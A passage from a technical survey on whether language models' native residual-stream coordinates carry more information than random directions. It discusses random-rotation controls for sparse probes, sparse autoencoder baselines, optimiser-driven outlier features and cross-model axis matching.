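| Accuracy, *k* = 1 | 97.7% | 52.9% | 60% | 92.1% | 60% |
| Accuracy, *k* = 10 | 97.7% | 59.0% | 74% | 93% | 74% |
| Accuracy, *k* = 100 | 97.7% | 76.5% | 92% | 96% | 92% |
| Dense-probe accuracy | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
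| Coordinate participation ratio | 1 | 768 | about 256 | about 4 | about 256 |
| Kurtosis about zero | 768 | 1 | 3 | about 193 | 3 |
| Entropy count | 1 | 768 | about 370 | about 38 | about 370 |
| Spectral participation ratio, class means | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spectral participation ratio, whole activation | 752 | 752 | 752 | 752 | 752 |
| Effective rank, whole activation | 764 | 764 | 764 | 764 | 764 |

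Rotation lowers the sparse accuracy of A and D and raises that of B. A change in either direction is evidence that the native axes are specially related to the variable.

At this width, scores vary little from one random rotation to the next. About nine in ten rotations give a one-coordinate accuracy between 58% and 61%.

### Running the random-rotation control

For a real network, a fair version of the random-rotation baseline goes as follows:

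1. Divide the examples into parts for selecting coordinates, training probes and testing them. Keep the same division in every basis.
2. Centre each native coordinate and divide it by its within-class standard deviation, estimated from the training part.
3. Rank the native coordinates, train the probes and test them for every *k*.
4. Fill a *d* × *d* matrix with independent Gaussian numbers and apply a QR decomposition, which factors it into an orthonormal matrix Q and a triangular matrix R. Flip the signs of Q's columns to make R's diagonal positive, and multiply all the activations by Q.
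5. Repeat step 3 from the beginning on the rotated coordinates, with the same ranking method and the same effort spent on tuning.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with new matrices.

Step 2 matters because a rotation mixes coordinates of different scales. Suppose a network uses encoding C but also has one outlier coordinate with a variance of 3,500, like the largest in GPT-2. In the native basis, the outlier's noise stays on its own axis, and the best single coordinate gives about 60% accuracy. After a rotation of the raw activations, the noise spreads to every coordinate, and the one with the largest mean difference gives only about 56% on average. This drop would make C appear concentrated, although it is a random direction. Standardising before the rotation removes the drop.

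Dividing by the overall standard deviation instead of the within-class one would cause a different error. In encoding A, the variable accounts for most of the variance of coordinate 1, so this would shrink the shift and lower the rotated one-coordinate accuracy from 60% to 54%. The within-class version uses the labels, but only to set scales, which don't affect the best native sparse probe.

The comparison should also use the same number of candidate directions from each basis. If the best of 16,384 neurons is compared with the best of 100 random directions, there are 164 times as many chances for a neuron to score well by luck. A full rotation matrix for a layer of that width has 268 million entries and takes up about a gigabyte in single precision, which is manageable. A researcher who reports the native result for the best layer or the best *k* should also select the best layer or *k*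 separately for each rotation.

The number of draws needed depends on the gap between native and rotated accuracy. Five or ten are enough when accuracy is 98% in the native basis and near 60% in every rotated one. For a formal test, the smallest possible *p*-value with *n* draws is 1/(*n* + 1), so a test at the 5% level needs at least 19 draws and a test at the 1% level needs at least 99. Testing 100 variables at a joint 5% level, with the threshold divided by 100, needs at least 1,999 draws.

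A report of the rotation control should include the native accuracy-versus-*k* curve, the median and range of the rotated curves, the number of rotations drawn and any rescaling. It should also give the dense probe's score in both bases. If the two dense scores differ noticeably, the penalty or the training procedure depends on the basis, and the sparse scores may have the same problem. The range over rotations reflects only the choice of axes, so the sampling error from a limited number of examples needs a separate estimate.

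Randomising the labels instead of the axes tests whether the best coordinate separates a concept better than chance, not whether that separation depends on the basis. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) looked for the single residual-stream coordinate whose sign best separates 50 tokens for a concept from the rest of the vocabulary. A score of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. In four language models, the best coordinate's score averaged 0.85 to 0.88 over about 175 concepts. When they repeated the search for 100 random sets of 50 tokens, the 95th percentile of the best scores was 0.63 to 0.65. This threshold correctly accounts for choosing the best of thousands of coordinates, but encoding C would also pass the test with enough examples.

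### Axes from the unembedding matrix

A network's weights can also supply a basis. The unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token, turns the final residual stream into a score for each token. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) used the principal directions of these rows as axes, ordered from highest to lowest variance. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match also rotates these axes, so the results don't depend on the native coordinates.

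They computed directions for 27 word-level concepts, such as verb forms and language pairs, by averaging the differences in final-layer activations between paired words. For each direction, they plotted the cumulative share of its squared length against the cumulative share of the unembedding's variance. The area between this curve and the diagonal is their "Gini deviation", which differs from the Gini index described earlier. It is negative when most of the squared length lies on low-variance axes. It averaged −0.28 and was negative in all 17 models.

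However, random directions also score between −0.16 and −0.28, because they spread about evenly over the axes while the variance is concentrated on some of them. If the top tenth of the axes hold 30% of the variance, for instance, a random direction has only about 10% of its squared length there, so its curve falls below the diagonal. When Acharya and colleagues compared the concepts with random directions of the same length, the average difference shrank to −0.08. The concepts lay further into the low-variance tail than the random directions in only 13 of the 17 models, the exceptions being two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE.

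For some of these models, the table also shows a second score, which is the share of the unembedding's variance that must be covered to reach half of a direction's squared length.

| Model | Concepts | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.000 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.000 | 0.783 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.927 | 0.849 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.908 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.620 | 0.736 |

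By this score, Mistral's concepts do lie further into the tail than random directions, so the two scores disagree about that model.

Neither score measures how many axes encode a concept. A concept on the last axis and one spread evenly over the lower half of the axes would both count as being in the tail, though their participation ratios would be 1 and *d*/2. The result also depends on where the concept direction comes from. For directions built from the paired words' rows in the unembedding, the Gini deviation was positive, averaging about 0.07 in four models, compared with about −0.10 for random token pairs.

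The same paper applies a rotation control to a method rather than a measure. Acharya and colleagues hoped that rescaling activations by the unembedding's spectrum would help carry concept directions from one language to another. They tried it with the true axes, and again with the true variances assigned to randomly drawn axes. Across 68 combinations of model and language pair, the true axes beat plain alignment 50.3% of the time and the random axes beat it 51.0% of the time, so any small benefit didn't come from the axes.

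### The advantage of a wide dictionary

A sparse autoencoder has more latents than its input has coordinates, so a sparse probe on latents can choose from a larger pool. In Gemma-2-2B, each layer's residual stream has 2,304 coordinates. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) analysed the model with autoencoders that have 16,384 latents per layer, or 425,984 over the whole model, compared with 239,616 MLP neurons.

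If the 768 orthonormal axes in the running example were replaced with 24,576 random directions, a dictionary 32 times as wide as the activation, accuracy for encoding C would rise from 60% to 62% using the best direction and from 74% to about 79% using the best ten. The gain grows very slowly with width, and even a million random directions would raise the best direction's accuracy to only 64%. A larger dictionary also increases the shifts that appear by chance. For an unrelated variable with 100 examples per value, the largest apparent shift would rise from about 0.47 with the 768 axes to 0.59 with the 24,576 directions.

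A trained autoencoder has further advantages because training places its directions where the activations tend to vary, as principal components do, and its latents are nonlinear. Each latent stays at zero until its input passes a threshold. The table of transformations at the start of this section doesn't cover such latents, and even a dense probe can score differently on them than on the original activations.

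In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the score depends on learned directions. An autoencoder's encoder determines how strongly each latent activates, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the latents. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, keeping either the encoder or the decoder at random values. The table gives the average accuracy of sparse probes on these autoencoders' latents, where guessing gives 0.50.

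| Autoencoder | Layer 12, *k* = 1 | Layer 12, *k* = 5 | Layer 19, *k* = 1 | Layer 19, *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.806 | 0.900 |
| Random decoder | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.730 | 0.818 |
| Random encoder | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.812 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how close 0.692 is to 0.721, and conclude that dictionary size alone can inflate sparse-probing scores. However, the gaps are wider in layer 19, and an encoder paired with a random decoder can still learn which inputs activate each latent. The random encoder is the more relevant control, because a probe uses only the latents' activations. It achieved 62 to 78% of the trained autoencoder's accuracy above chance. Random directions with suitable thresholds can therefore produce most of the score, but training adds a substantial amount.

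### Sparse probes on learned dictionaries

*AdaptiveK* describes the usual test of a dictionary, which covers 35 yes-or-no tasks. The test ranks latents by raw mean difference, which favours latents with large scales, and scores each probe on 1,000 held-out examples.

By this kind of test, learned dictionaries are good coordinates for many variables, but they don't seem to make information easier to read. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found no improvement over ordinary probes on the original activations across more than 100 datasets. Some of its early results favoured autoencoders, but stronger baselines overturned them.

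Nalagatla and colleagues compared a trained dictionary with one that needs no training. To build the untrained dictionary, they grouped tokens whose unembedding rows have similar patterns of positive and negative signs, and recorded the coordinates on which each group's signs agree. Each group acts as a latent, whose value is the share of those coordinates with the expected sign. They probed Gemma 3-4B on four text-classification datasets, with about 16,000 latents in each dictionary.

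| *k* | Trained autoencoder | Untrained sign dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.837 |
| 5 | 0.940 | 0.921 |
| 10 | 0.947 | 0.936 |
| 20 | 0.949 | 0.945 |
| 50 | 0.944 | 0.946 |

Training helps most when the probe can use only one or two latents, the case that matters for concentration. A trained dictionary with 262,144 latents, tested on two of the datasets, did no better than the untrained one at any *k*. This is consistent with the selection advantage growing slowly with width.

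The untrained dictionary also depends on where the origin is, which makes no difference to a linear probe. Its latents use signs, so one first has to subtract an average from the activations. On two datasets, the gap at *k* = 1 was 0.059 with an average over isolated tokens and 0.018 with an average over running text. The two averages give opposite signs for 48.5% of the coordinates.

A learned basis is also less stable than a native one. *Beyond SAEs* trained seven types of dictionary three times each from different random starts and matched their elements between runs. For the six types of autoencoder, matched elements had an average cosine similarity of about 0.71, but the probing scores hardly changed between runs. On GPT-2 Small, AUROC ranged across dictionary types from 0.67 to 0.75 with one latent and from 0.75 to 0.80 with five, and the standard deviation over runs rounded to 0.00.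 A sparse-probe result on latents may therefore be reproducible even when retraining produces different latents.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each unit's activation distribution differs between classes, using a distance from 0 to 1, and averaged over all units to avoid selection. The units were the native coordinates of one layer of Gemma-2-2B or the latents of two autoencoders.

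| Dataset | Native coordinates | About 16,000 latents | About 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.259 | 0.364 | 0.392 |
| AG News (topics) | 0.339 | 0.649 | 0.692 |
| Emotions | 0.296 | 0.431 | 0.427 |
| DBpedia (14 categories) | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.183 | 0.386 | 0.219 |

The latents score higher on every dataset, but the wider autoencoder isn't always better. Part of the latents' advantage may come from Fereidouni and colleagues' rule that a unit gets the maximum score of 1 if all its activations belong to one class. A latent that is active on just a few inputs can easily meet that condition by chance, but a native coordinate almost never does because it is almost never exactly zero.

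### Circuits in neurons and in latents

Researchers can also compare bases using the model's behaviour instead of a probe. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for small circuits that make a verb agree with its subject. Here, a circuit is a set of units that preserves the model's preference for the correct verb form when every other unit is held at its average value. They used 300 pairs of sentences, such as "The parents are" and "The parent is", to rank the units of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on the output. They then tested circuits of increasing size on 40 new pairs.

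Circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs. Each layer's output is a linear function of its neurons, so switching from one to the other is close to a pure change of basis. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference in size to the neurons' privileged basis. The neurons' estimated effects also included more extreme values than those of other coordinates, so a few neurons could account for much of the behaviour. The same pattern appeared in two Gemma 2 models.

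Neuron circuits were also nearly as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder latents, but the difference depended on how the units were ranked. With integrated gradients, which average a unit's effect over several steps between two inputs, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger. With RelP, a newer method that replaces the network's nonlinear operations with linear approximations when it computes gradients, about 200 neurons were enough for a nearly complete circuit, roughly the same number as with latents. There were fewer neurons to choose from, with 14,336 in each MLP layer compared with 32,768 autoencoder latents per layer.

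These counts aren't directly comparable with the sparse-probe results. They include units from all layers, count the same neuron at two token positions as two units, and cover a whole behaviour rather than one variable. Switching from neurons to MLP outputs also changes more than the axes, since it reduces the dimensions per layer from 14,336 to 4,096. Randomly rotating the neurons' activations and searching for circuits again would show how much of the hundredfold difference comes from the axes alone.

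## Do a language model's own coordinates carry more than random directions?

In the residual stream, a model's own coordinates carry slightly more than random directions do. The network could compute the same function with different axes, but training makes the existing ones distinctive. High kurtosis shows that some coordinates have unusually large values. To test whether single coordinates track anything in particular, researchers match them with other models or with linguistic features, and these tests find a small effect.

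### Why the axes should be arbitrary

The first section mentioned that one can rotate the residual stream and undo the rotation inside the matrices. To see why, suppose a layer reads the stream $x$ through a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, computes a vector $h$ from the result, and adds $W_{\text{out}}h$ back to the stream. For any rotation $R$,

$$W_{\text{in}}\,x = (W_{\text{in}}R^{\top})(Rx), \qquad R(x + W_{\text{out}}h) = Rx + (RW_{\text{out}})h.$$

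Suppose we replace each layer's reading matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}R^{\top}$ and its writing matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ with $RW_{\text{out}}$, where $R$ is orthogonal. The stream then holds $Rx$ instead of $x$, but every layer computes the same $h$. So if one network encodes tense on a single coordinate, there is another that spreads it over all of them. The two networks behave identically, so the training loss can't favour either one.

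Normalisation layers complicate this only a little. They divide the vector by its length, which a rotation doesn't change. LayerNorm, a common version, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own gain. The neighbouring matrices can absorb both steps, so neither step limits which functions a rotated network can compute. But the gains do give each coordinate its own parameter during training.

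The argument fails for MLP neurons because they apply a nonlinear function. For example, ReLU turns the inputs (1, −1) of two neurons into (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, but rotating the output (1, 0) by the same angle gives (0.71, 0.71). A layer with rotated neurons therefore computes a different function.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that nonlinearities can force neurons in separate networks to match one by one. Suppose that, in two successive layers, a linear map plus a constant converts the inputs of the first network's neurons into the inputs of the second's. Each ReLU puts a kink in its network's function where the ReLU's input crosses zero. A linear map can't create or remove kinks, so both networks must have them in the same places. Each neuron therefore matches a single neuron in the other network,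 up to a change of scale. The theorem covers only neurons whose inputs cross zero on the data and whose outputs the next layer uses. If a task needs at least 600 such neurons in a layer of 1,000, at least 60% of the layer must match. The theorem doesn't apply to the residual stream, because no such nonlinearity acts on it.

The symmetry argument also doesn't account for which of the equivalent networks training produces. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in proportion to the gradient of the loss. Rotating the stream before training with SGD and rotating it back afterwards gives the same model. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, instead scales the step for each weight by that weight's own recent gradients.

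Unlike SGD, Adam takes a training path that depends on the axes in which the computer stores the weights. For example, if a model has two weights and the steepest way downhill is (2, 1), SGD moves along (2, 1) in any basis. Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount, along (1, 1). In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same downhill direction becomes (0.71, 2.12). Adam again moves equally along both axes, which is a step along (1, 0) in the original axes.

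### Outliers in a 200-million-parameter model

Before 2023, Tim Dettmers had reported that certain residual-stream coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues asked why such values should line up with coordinates. They studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual-stream coordinates, and counted any value with an absolute value above 6 as an outlier. Over about 131,000 tokens, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with at least one outlier, or roughly 2 to 5%. The average kurtosis of the activation vectors was far above 3, and it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

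LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the heavy-tailed activations. One experiment replaced it with a version that doesn't subtract the mean and has one gain for all coordinates, so that a rotation makes no difference to it. The model trained equally well, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

Rounding was the other possible cause. Adding a small number to a large one loses digits, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features on separate coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues rotated the residual stream of a trained model and adjusted the weight matrices to compensate. The loss, about 3.02 nats, changed far less than it does between random seeds. They then trained two models with random rotations built in. One used the same rotation whenever a layer read from or wrote to the stream, and the other used a different rotation each time.

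| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis in the axes of the layers' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Far above 3 | Same axes |
| One shared rotation | About 3 | About as high as the baseline |
| Separate rotations | About 3 | Slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

All three models reached essentially the same loss. Apart from rounding, the shared-rotation model is the baseline with its stream written in different axes. Its outliers stayed with the axes of the weights, which is strong evidence against rounding in the stream as their cause. In the model with separate rotations, the layers share no axes along which outliers can build up, and the outliers nearly vanished.

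Adam was the most likely remaining explanation, since it treats every weight separately. Elhage and colleagues didn't claim to have proved that Adam was the cause, because they hadn't tried another optimiser.

### Training without Adam, or with Adam in rotated axes

*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compares optimisers on GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. It also introduces OrthoAdam, which applies a fixed random rotation to each gradient, runs Adam on the result, and rotates the step back.

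Most of these models also had normalisation layers with a single gain and a modified softmax that let attention heads attend to nothing. Ordinary softmax forces each head's attention weights to add up to 1, so a head that has nothing useful to contribute tends to put its weight on the first token. Lower perplexity is better.

| Optimiser | Architecture | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Both changes | 140.0 | 26.6 |
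| RMSProp | Both changes | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | Both changes | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | Both changes | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | Both changes | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | Ordinary softmax | 323.0 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | 188.4 | 26.6 |
| OrthoAdam | One gain per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |

The first five rows support the claim that Adam produces outliers. RMSProp, which also scales each weight's step separately, produces them too. The SGD models trained for eight times as many steps as the others, so their low kurtosis isn't due to a lack of training. OrthoAdam combines low kurtosis with a perplexity close to Adam's. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together reduced kurtosis from 352 to 3.0 for tokens after the first, without raising perplexity.

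The last three rows show that rotating the optimiser isn't enough. Separate gains single out the native axes, which would explain why they bring the outliers back. The result for ordinary softmax is harder to explain. Attention to the first token may well give that token an extreme vector, but attention scores don't change when the stream rotates, so softmax can't determine which axes the extreme values fall on. Presumably some other part of the training still depended on the coordinates, but Kaul and colleagues didn't isolate it.

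The optimisers SOAP and Shampoo compute their axes from the gradients instead of picking them at random. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) compared SOAP with AdamW, a variant of Adam, on models with 125 million parameters. Kurtosis was 5.1 with SOAP and 25.6 to 61.4 with AdamW, depending on its settings. SOAP also had the lowest perplexity.

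These values aren't comparable with those of Kaul and colleagues, who first compute each coordinate's typical size over many inputs and then take the kurtosis of those sizes, so their score is 1 when all coordinates are equally large. In a random basis, the score would average 1 + 2/PR, where PR is the spectral participation ratio of the activations computed without subtracting their mean. This average is always between 1 and 3, so the model trained with SOAP still had some outliers along its native axes.

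Removing the normalisation layers, with other changes to keep training stable, also lowered the AdamW range, to between 3.6 and 12.0. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it kept the peak below 10, compared with more than 600 for the standard design. Smaller learning rates reduced outliers too. He and colleagues suggest that extreme outliers come from combining normalisation layers with an optimiser that scales each weight separately.

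More recent results also point to more than one cause. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, trained 24-layer models with AdamW and with KL Shampoo, a newer relative of Shampoo. KL Shampoo greatly slowed the growth of kurtosis but left it well above the Gaussian value of 3. Kurtosis stayed near 3 only when they also removed the residual connections, so that each layer replaced the stream instead of adding to it. Removing the connections reduced average accuracy on eight tasks from 0.452 to 0.435. For Muon, another optimiser that works on whole matrices, *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) reports lower activation kurtosis than with Adam on four benchmarks, slightly higher kurtosis on two and practically no difference on the other two.

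Ji and colleagues use a simplified model to explain the role of residual connections. When a matrix mixes *d* independent coordinates, each output is a sum of many terms, so its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) shrinks by a factor of about *d*. A residual connection passes every coordinate on unmixed, so heavy tails carry over from layer to layer. This explains how outliers persist, but not why they appear on the native axes. For them to appear there, some part of training still has to treat the coordinates separately.

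### A large coordinate may carry no variable

Heavy tails show that some coordinates are unusual, but they don't show that the network stores any variable in those coordinates. A coordinate with a large constant value is enough to produce heavy tails, even though it can't distinguish one input from another. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) defines massive activations by a few dimensions that are persistently large regardless of the input.

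Nazari, Tumma and colleagues (2026), in *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think*, tested what such a coordinate does. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models that differed in how they move information between tokens. The models with softmax attention developed one dominant residual-stream coordinate, whose value was nearly constant across tokens and layers. The researchers either deleted this coordinate from the input to the attention layers or replaced it with its average over tokens. They did the same in a recurrent model, which uses a running memory that gradually fades instead of attention. The table shows how much each change increased perplexity.

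| Model | Coordinate deleted | Coordinate replaced by its average |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 2,765% | 7.9% |
| Softmax attention with normalised queries and keys | 389% | 2.7% |
| Recurrent model | 9.9% | 1.7% |

The softmax models need the coordinate to be large but hardly need it to vary between tokens. In effect, it adds a constant to the queries and keys from which the model computes attention. Only the variation between tokens could encode a variable, and removing it makes the models 3 to 8% worse. A researcher who deleted the whole coordinate and saw the model collapse could easily and mistakenly conclude that it stored something important.

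*S2D* (2026) argues that the extreme size of outliers is a preventable by-product of optimisers like Adam, not something networks need. This is compatible with the damage caused by deleting outliers. The models with built-in rotations show that a transformer can learn equally well without outliers in its stream, but a transformer that has learned to rely on an outlier fails when that outlier is removed.

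The absence of heavy tails doesn't rule out concentration either, as encoding A showed in the section on kurtosis. To find out what coordinates carry, we have to compare them with something outside the activation vector.

### Rotating the units of image networks

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) made such a comparison for AlexNet, an image classifier. They used images in which people had labelled the pixels that show 1,197 concepts, such as lamps, colours and textures. For each of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, they marked the places where the unit's activation was in its top 0.5%. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap between these places and the labelled pixels was more than 4% of their combined area. They counted how many different concepts had a detector.

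A random rotation reduced the number of detected concepts by 80%, even though the rotated units contained exactly the same information. The number fell gradually as the amount of rotation increased. If interpretable concepts lay in most directions, a rotation would replace some detectors with others and leave the total about the same.

The 80% figure depends on the threshold, because a unit whose overlap falls from 4.1% to 3.9% stops counting. The native axes clearly matter here, but this is less surprising than it would be in a residual stream, because AlexNet applies ReLU to each unit.

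Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, compared image networks with one another, which requires no labelled concepts. They matched units with similar responses across two networks, then gradually rotated one of the networks. The match worsened whether the networks differed in their random starting weights, architecture or training data. Different networks therefore tend to learn similar units, including many with no obvious meaning.

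### Matching single axes in 12 language models

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied this kind of test to the residual streams of 12 language models. The models had between 124 million and 3 billion parameters and came from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Pythia and Mamba families. Mamba models are recurrent and have no attention layers.

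The test compares a model's coordinates with a set of targets, such as the coordinates of another model. For each target, it finds the coordinate that correlates most strongly with it on one set of sentences, then measures that pair's correlation on new sentences. The score is the average over all targets. De Varda and colleagues rotated the model's activations in ten steps towards a random basis and repeated the matching at each step, with ten different rotations. They left out the first token of each sentence because its activations were often orders of magnitude larger and had inflated the results.

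The study compared Pythia-160M with the other 11 models and with a copy of itself trained from a different random seed, using 627 sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the native axes and 0.25 with random ones, a difference of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). The correlation was higher with the native axes in all 12 pairs. The two Pythia models had the highest correlation, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it did for other pairs.

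Khosla and Williams criticise this type of score because several targets can share one coordinate, so a wide network tends to look similar to everything. This weakness affects the scores themselves more than the gap, since a rotation doesn't change a model's width.

The next comparison was with brain scans of people reading the same sentences. The targets were voxels, small volumes of brain tissue, in regions that process language. Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. The correlations are very small, partly because the scans are noisy, but rotation lowered them for all 12 models in both experiments.

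The comparison with linguistic features is the closest to a test of concentration. Three of the tasks test whether a single coordinate distinguishes correct from incorrect endings on invented words, grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, or correct from incorrect category statements ("caterpillars, and other insects" as opposed to "gems"). The other two compare coordinates with people's ratings of 13,372 words, one using ratings for six senses such as sight and touch, and the other using ratings for three emotional qualities such as pleasantness.

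| Feature | Native minus random | Models with a positive gap | Correlation with the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Category statements | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

De Varda and colleagues searched for the rotation with the highest matching score. The rotation they found beat the native axes by a wide margin in every model and on every feature. They call the native axes "partially canonical" because these score between random axes and the best ones.

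The position between the two extremes means less than the name suggests, though. As the last section explained, some rotation always places an axis along a linear probe's direction, so almost any basis chosen without the labels would fall short of the best one, and the comparison with random axes is the informative one. One rotation fitted to all the feature tasks at once did about as well as separate rotations, which is also unsurprising because the tasks have only 23 targets between them and the models have at least 768 dimensions. Still, the best rotation shows that the streams contain much more linearly readable information about these features than any one native coordinate does.

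### What a gap of 0.02 implies for concentration

In the running example's encoding C, which is a random direction, the best of the 768 coordinates has a correlation of about 0.24 with the variable. The correlation is 0.82 in D, where one coordinate has half of the squared shift, and 0.89 in A.

In this example, an increase of 0.018, the smallest gap in the table, would raise the best coordinate's share of the squared shift from 1.5% to about 1.7%. An increase of 0.054, the largest gap, would raise it to about 2.3%. If every variable in a language model had a gap of this size, the accuracy-versus-*k* curves would be almost the same as those for random directions.

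The gap is an average, however, so very different arrangements could produce it. Every coordinate could be slightly better aligned than a random direction. Or 3% of the targets could have a match that is better by 0.7 in the native basis while the other 97% gain nothing, which also gives an average of 0.021. A few variables would then be highly concentrated. The gap would be consistent across models in both cases, so its consistency can't be used to distinguish them.

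De Varda and colleagues also trained a dense linear readout for each feature and computed the kurtosis of its weights. In every model, the kurtosis was higher in the native basis than in random ones. Unlike the kurtosis of an activation vector, the kurtosis of these weights is evidence about where a variable is encoded, because it measures how unevenly the variable's readout weights the coordinates. They gave all coordinates the same scale before fitting the readouts, so the result shouldn't simply reflect coordinates with large values. But some of the largest weights may belong to coordinates that only cancel noise.

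The gap mostly develops during training. In Pythia models of five sizes, de Varda and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed only in their random seed. The gap averaged 0.003 before training, which was not statistically significant, and 0.014 at the end. The largest increase came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

Adam is one possible cause. It scales the update to each MLP output weight separately, and these weights determine how much each neuron adds to each residual-stream coordinate. If a few neurons supply most of a coordinate's input, the coordinate will respond to much the same things as those neurons. Neurons in different models can converge, so the coordinates could then converge too. De Varda and colleagues propose this explanation but haven't tested it.

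### The case for each view

The argument that the coordinates are arbitrary is that a transformer seems to depend on them very little. The models with separate rotations at every layer reached the same loss as the baseline. OrthoAdam, together with changes to softmax and normalisation, removed the outliers without raising perplexity. The dominant coordinate in Nazari and colleagues' models mainly supplies a constant. Even in de Varda and colleagues' comparison of models, random axes retained more than 90% of the native score. On this evidence, a researcher who studied only directions, not coordinates, would miss very little on average.

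The other side can reply that the symmetry argument covers every network that could compute the same function, while people study the ones that training produces. The axes of models from six families, with different architectures and training data, match more than expected by chance, and this match grows during training. The native axes also have an advantage for brain responses and for all five kinds of linguistic feature. A measure that gives the same result in every rotated basis could not detect any of this. Someone monitoring a single variable may also care more about whether it is one of a few concentrated exceptions than about the average coordinate.

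Both arguments can be right, because a network can acquire axis-aligned coordinates without needing them. The evidence suggests a weak average preference for the native axes in the residual stream, but a few coordinates may account for most of it. The distribution of the gap over individual targets would show whether they do. Repeating the matching test on models trained with SGD or OrthoAdam would show whether Adam causes the shared axes as well as the outliers.
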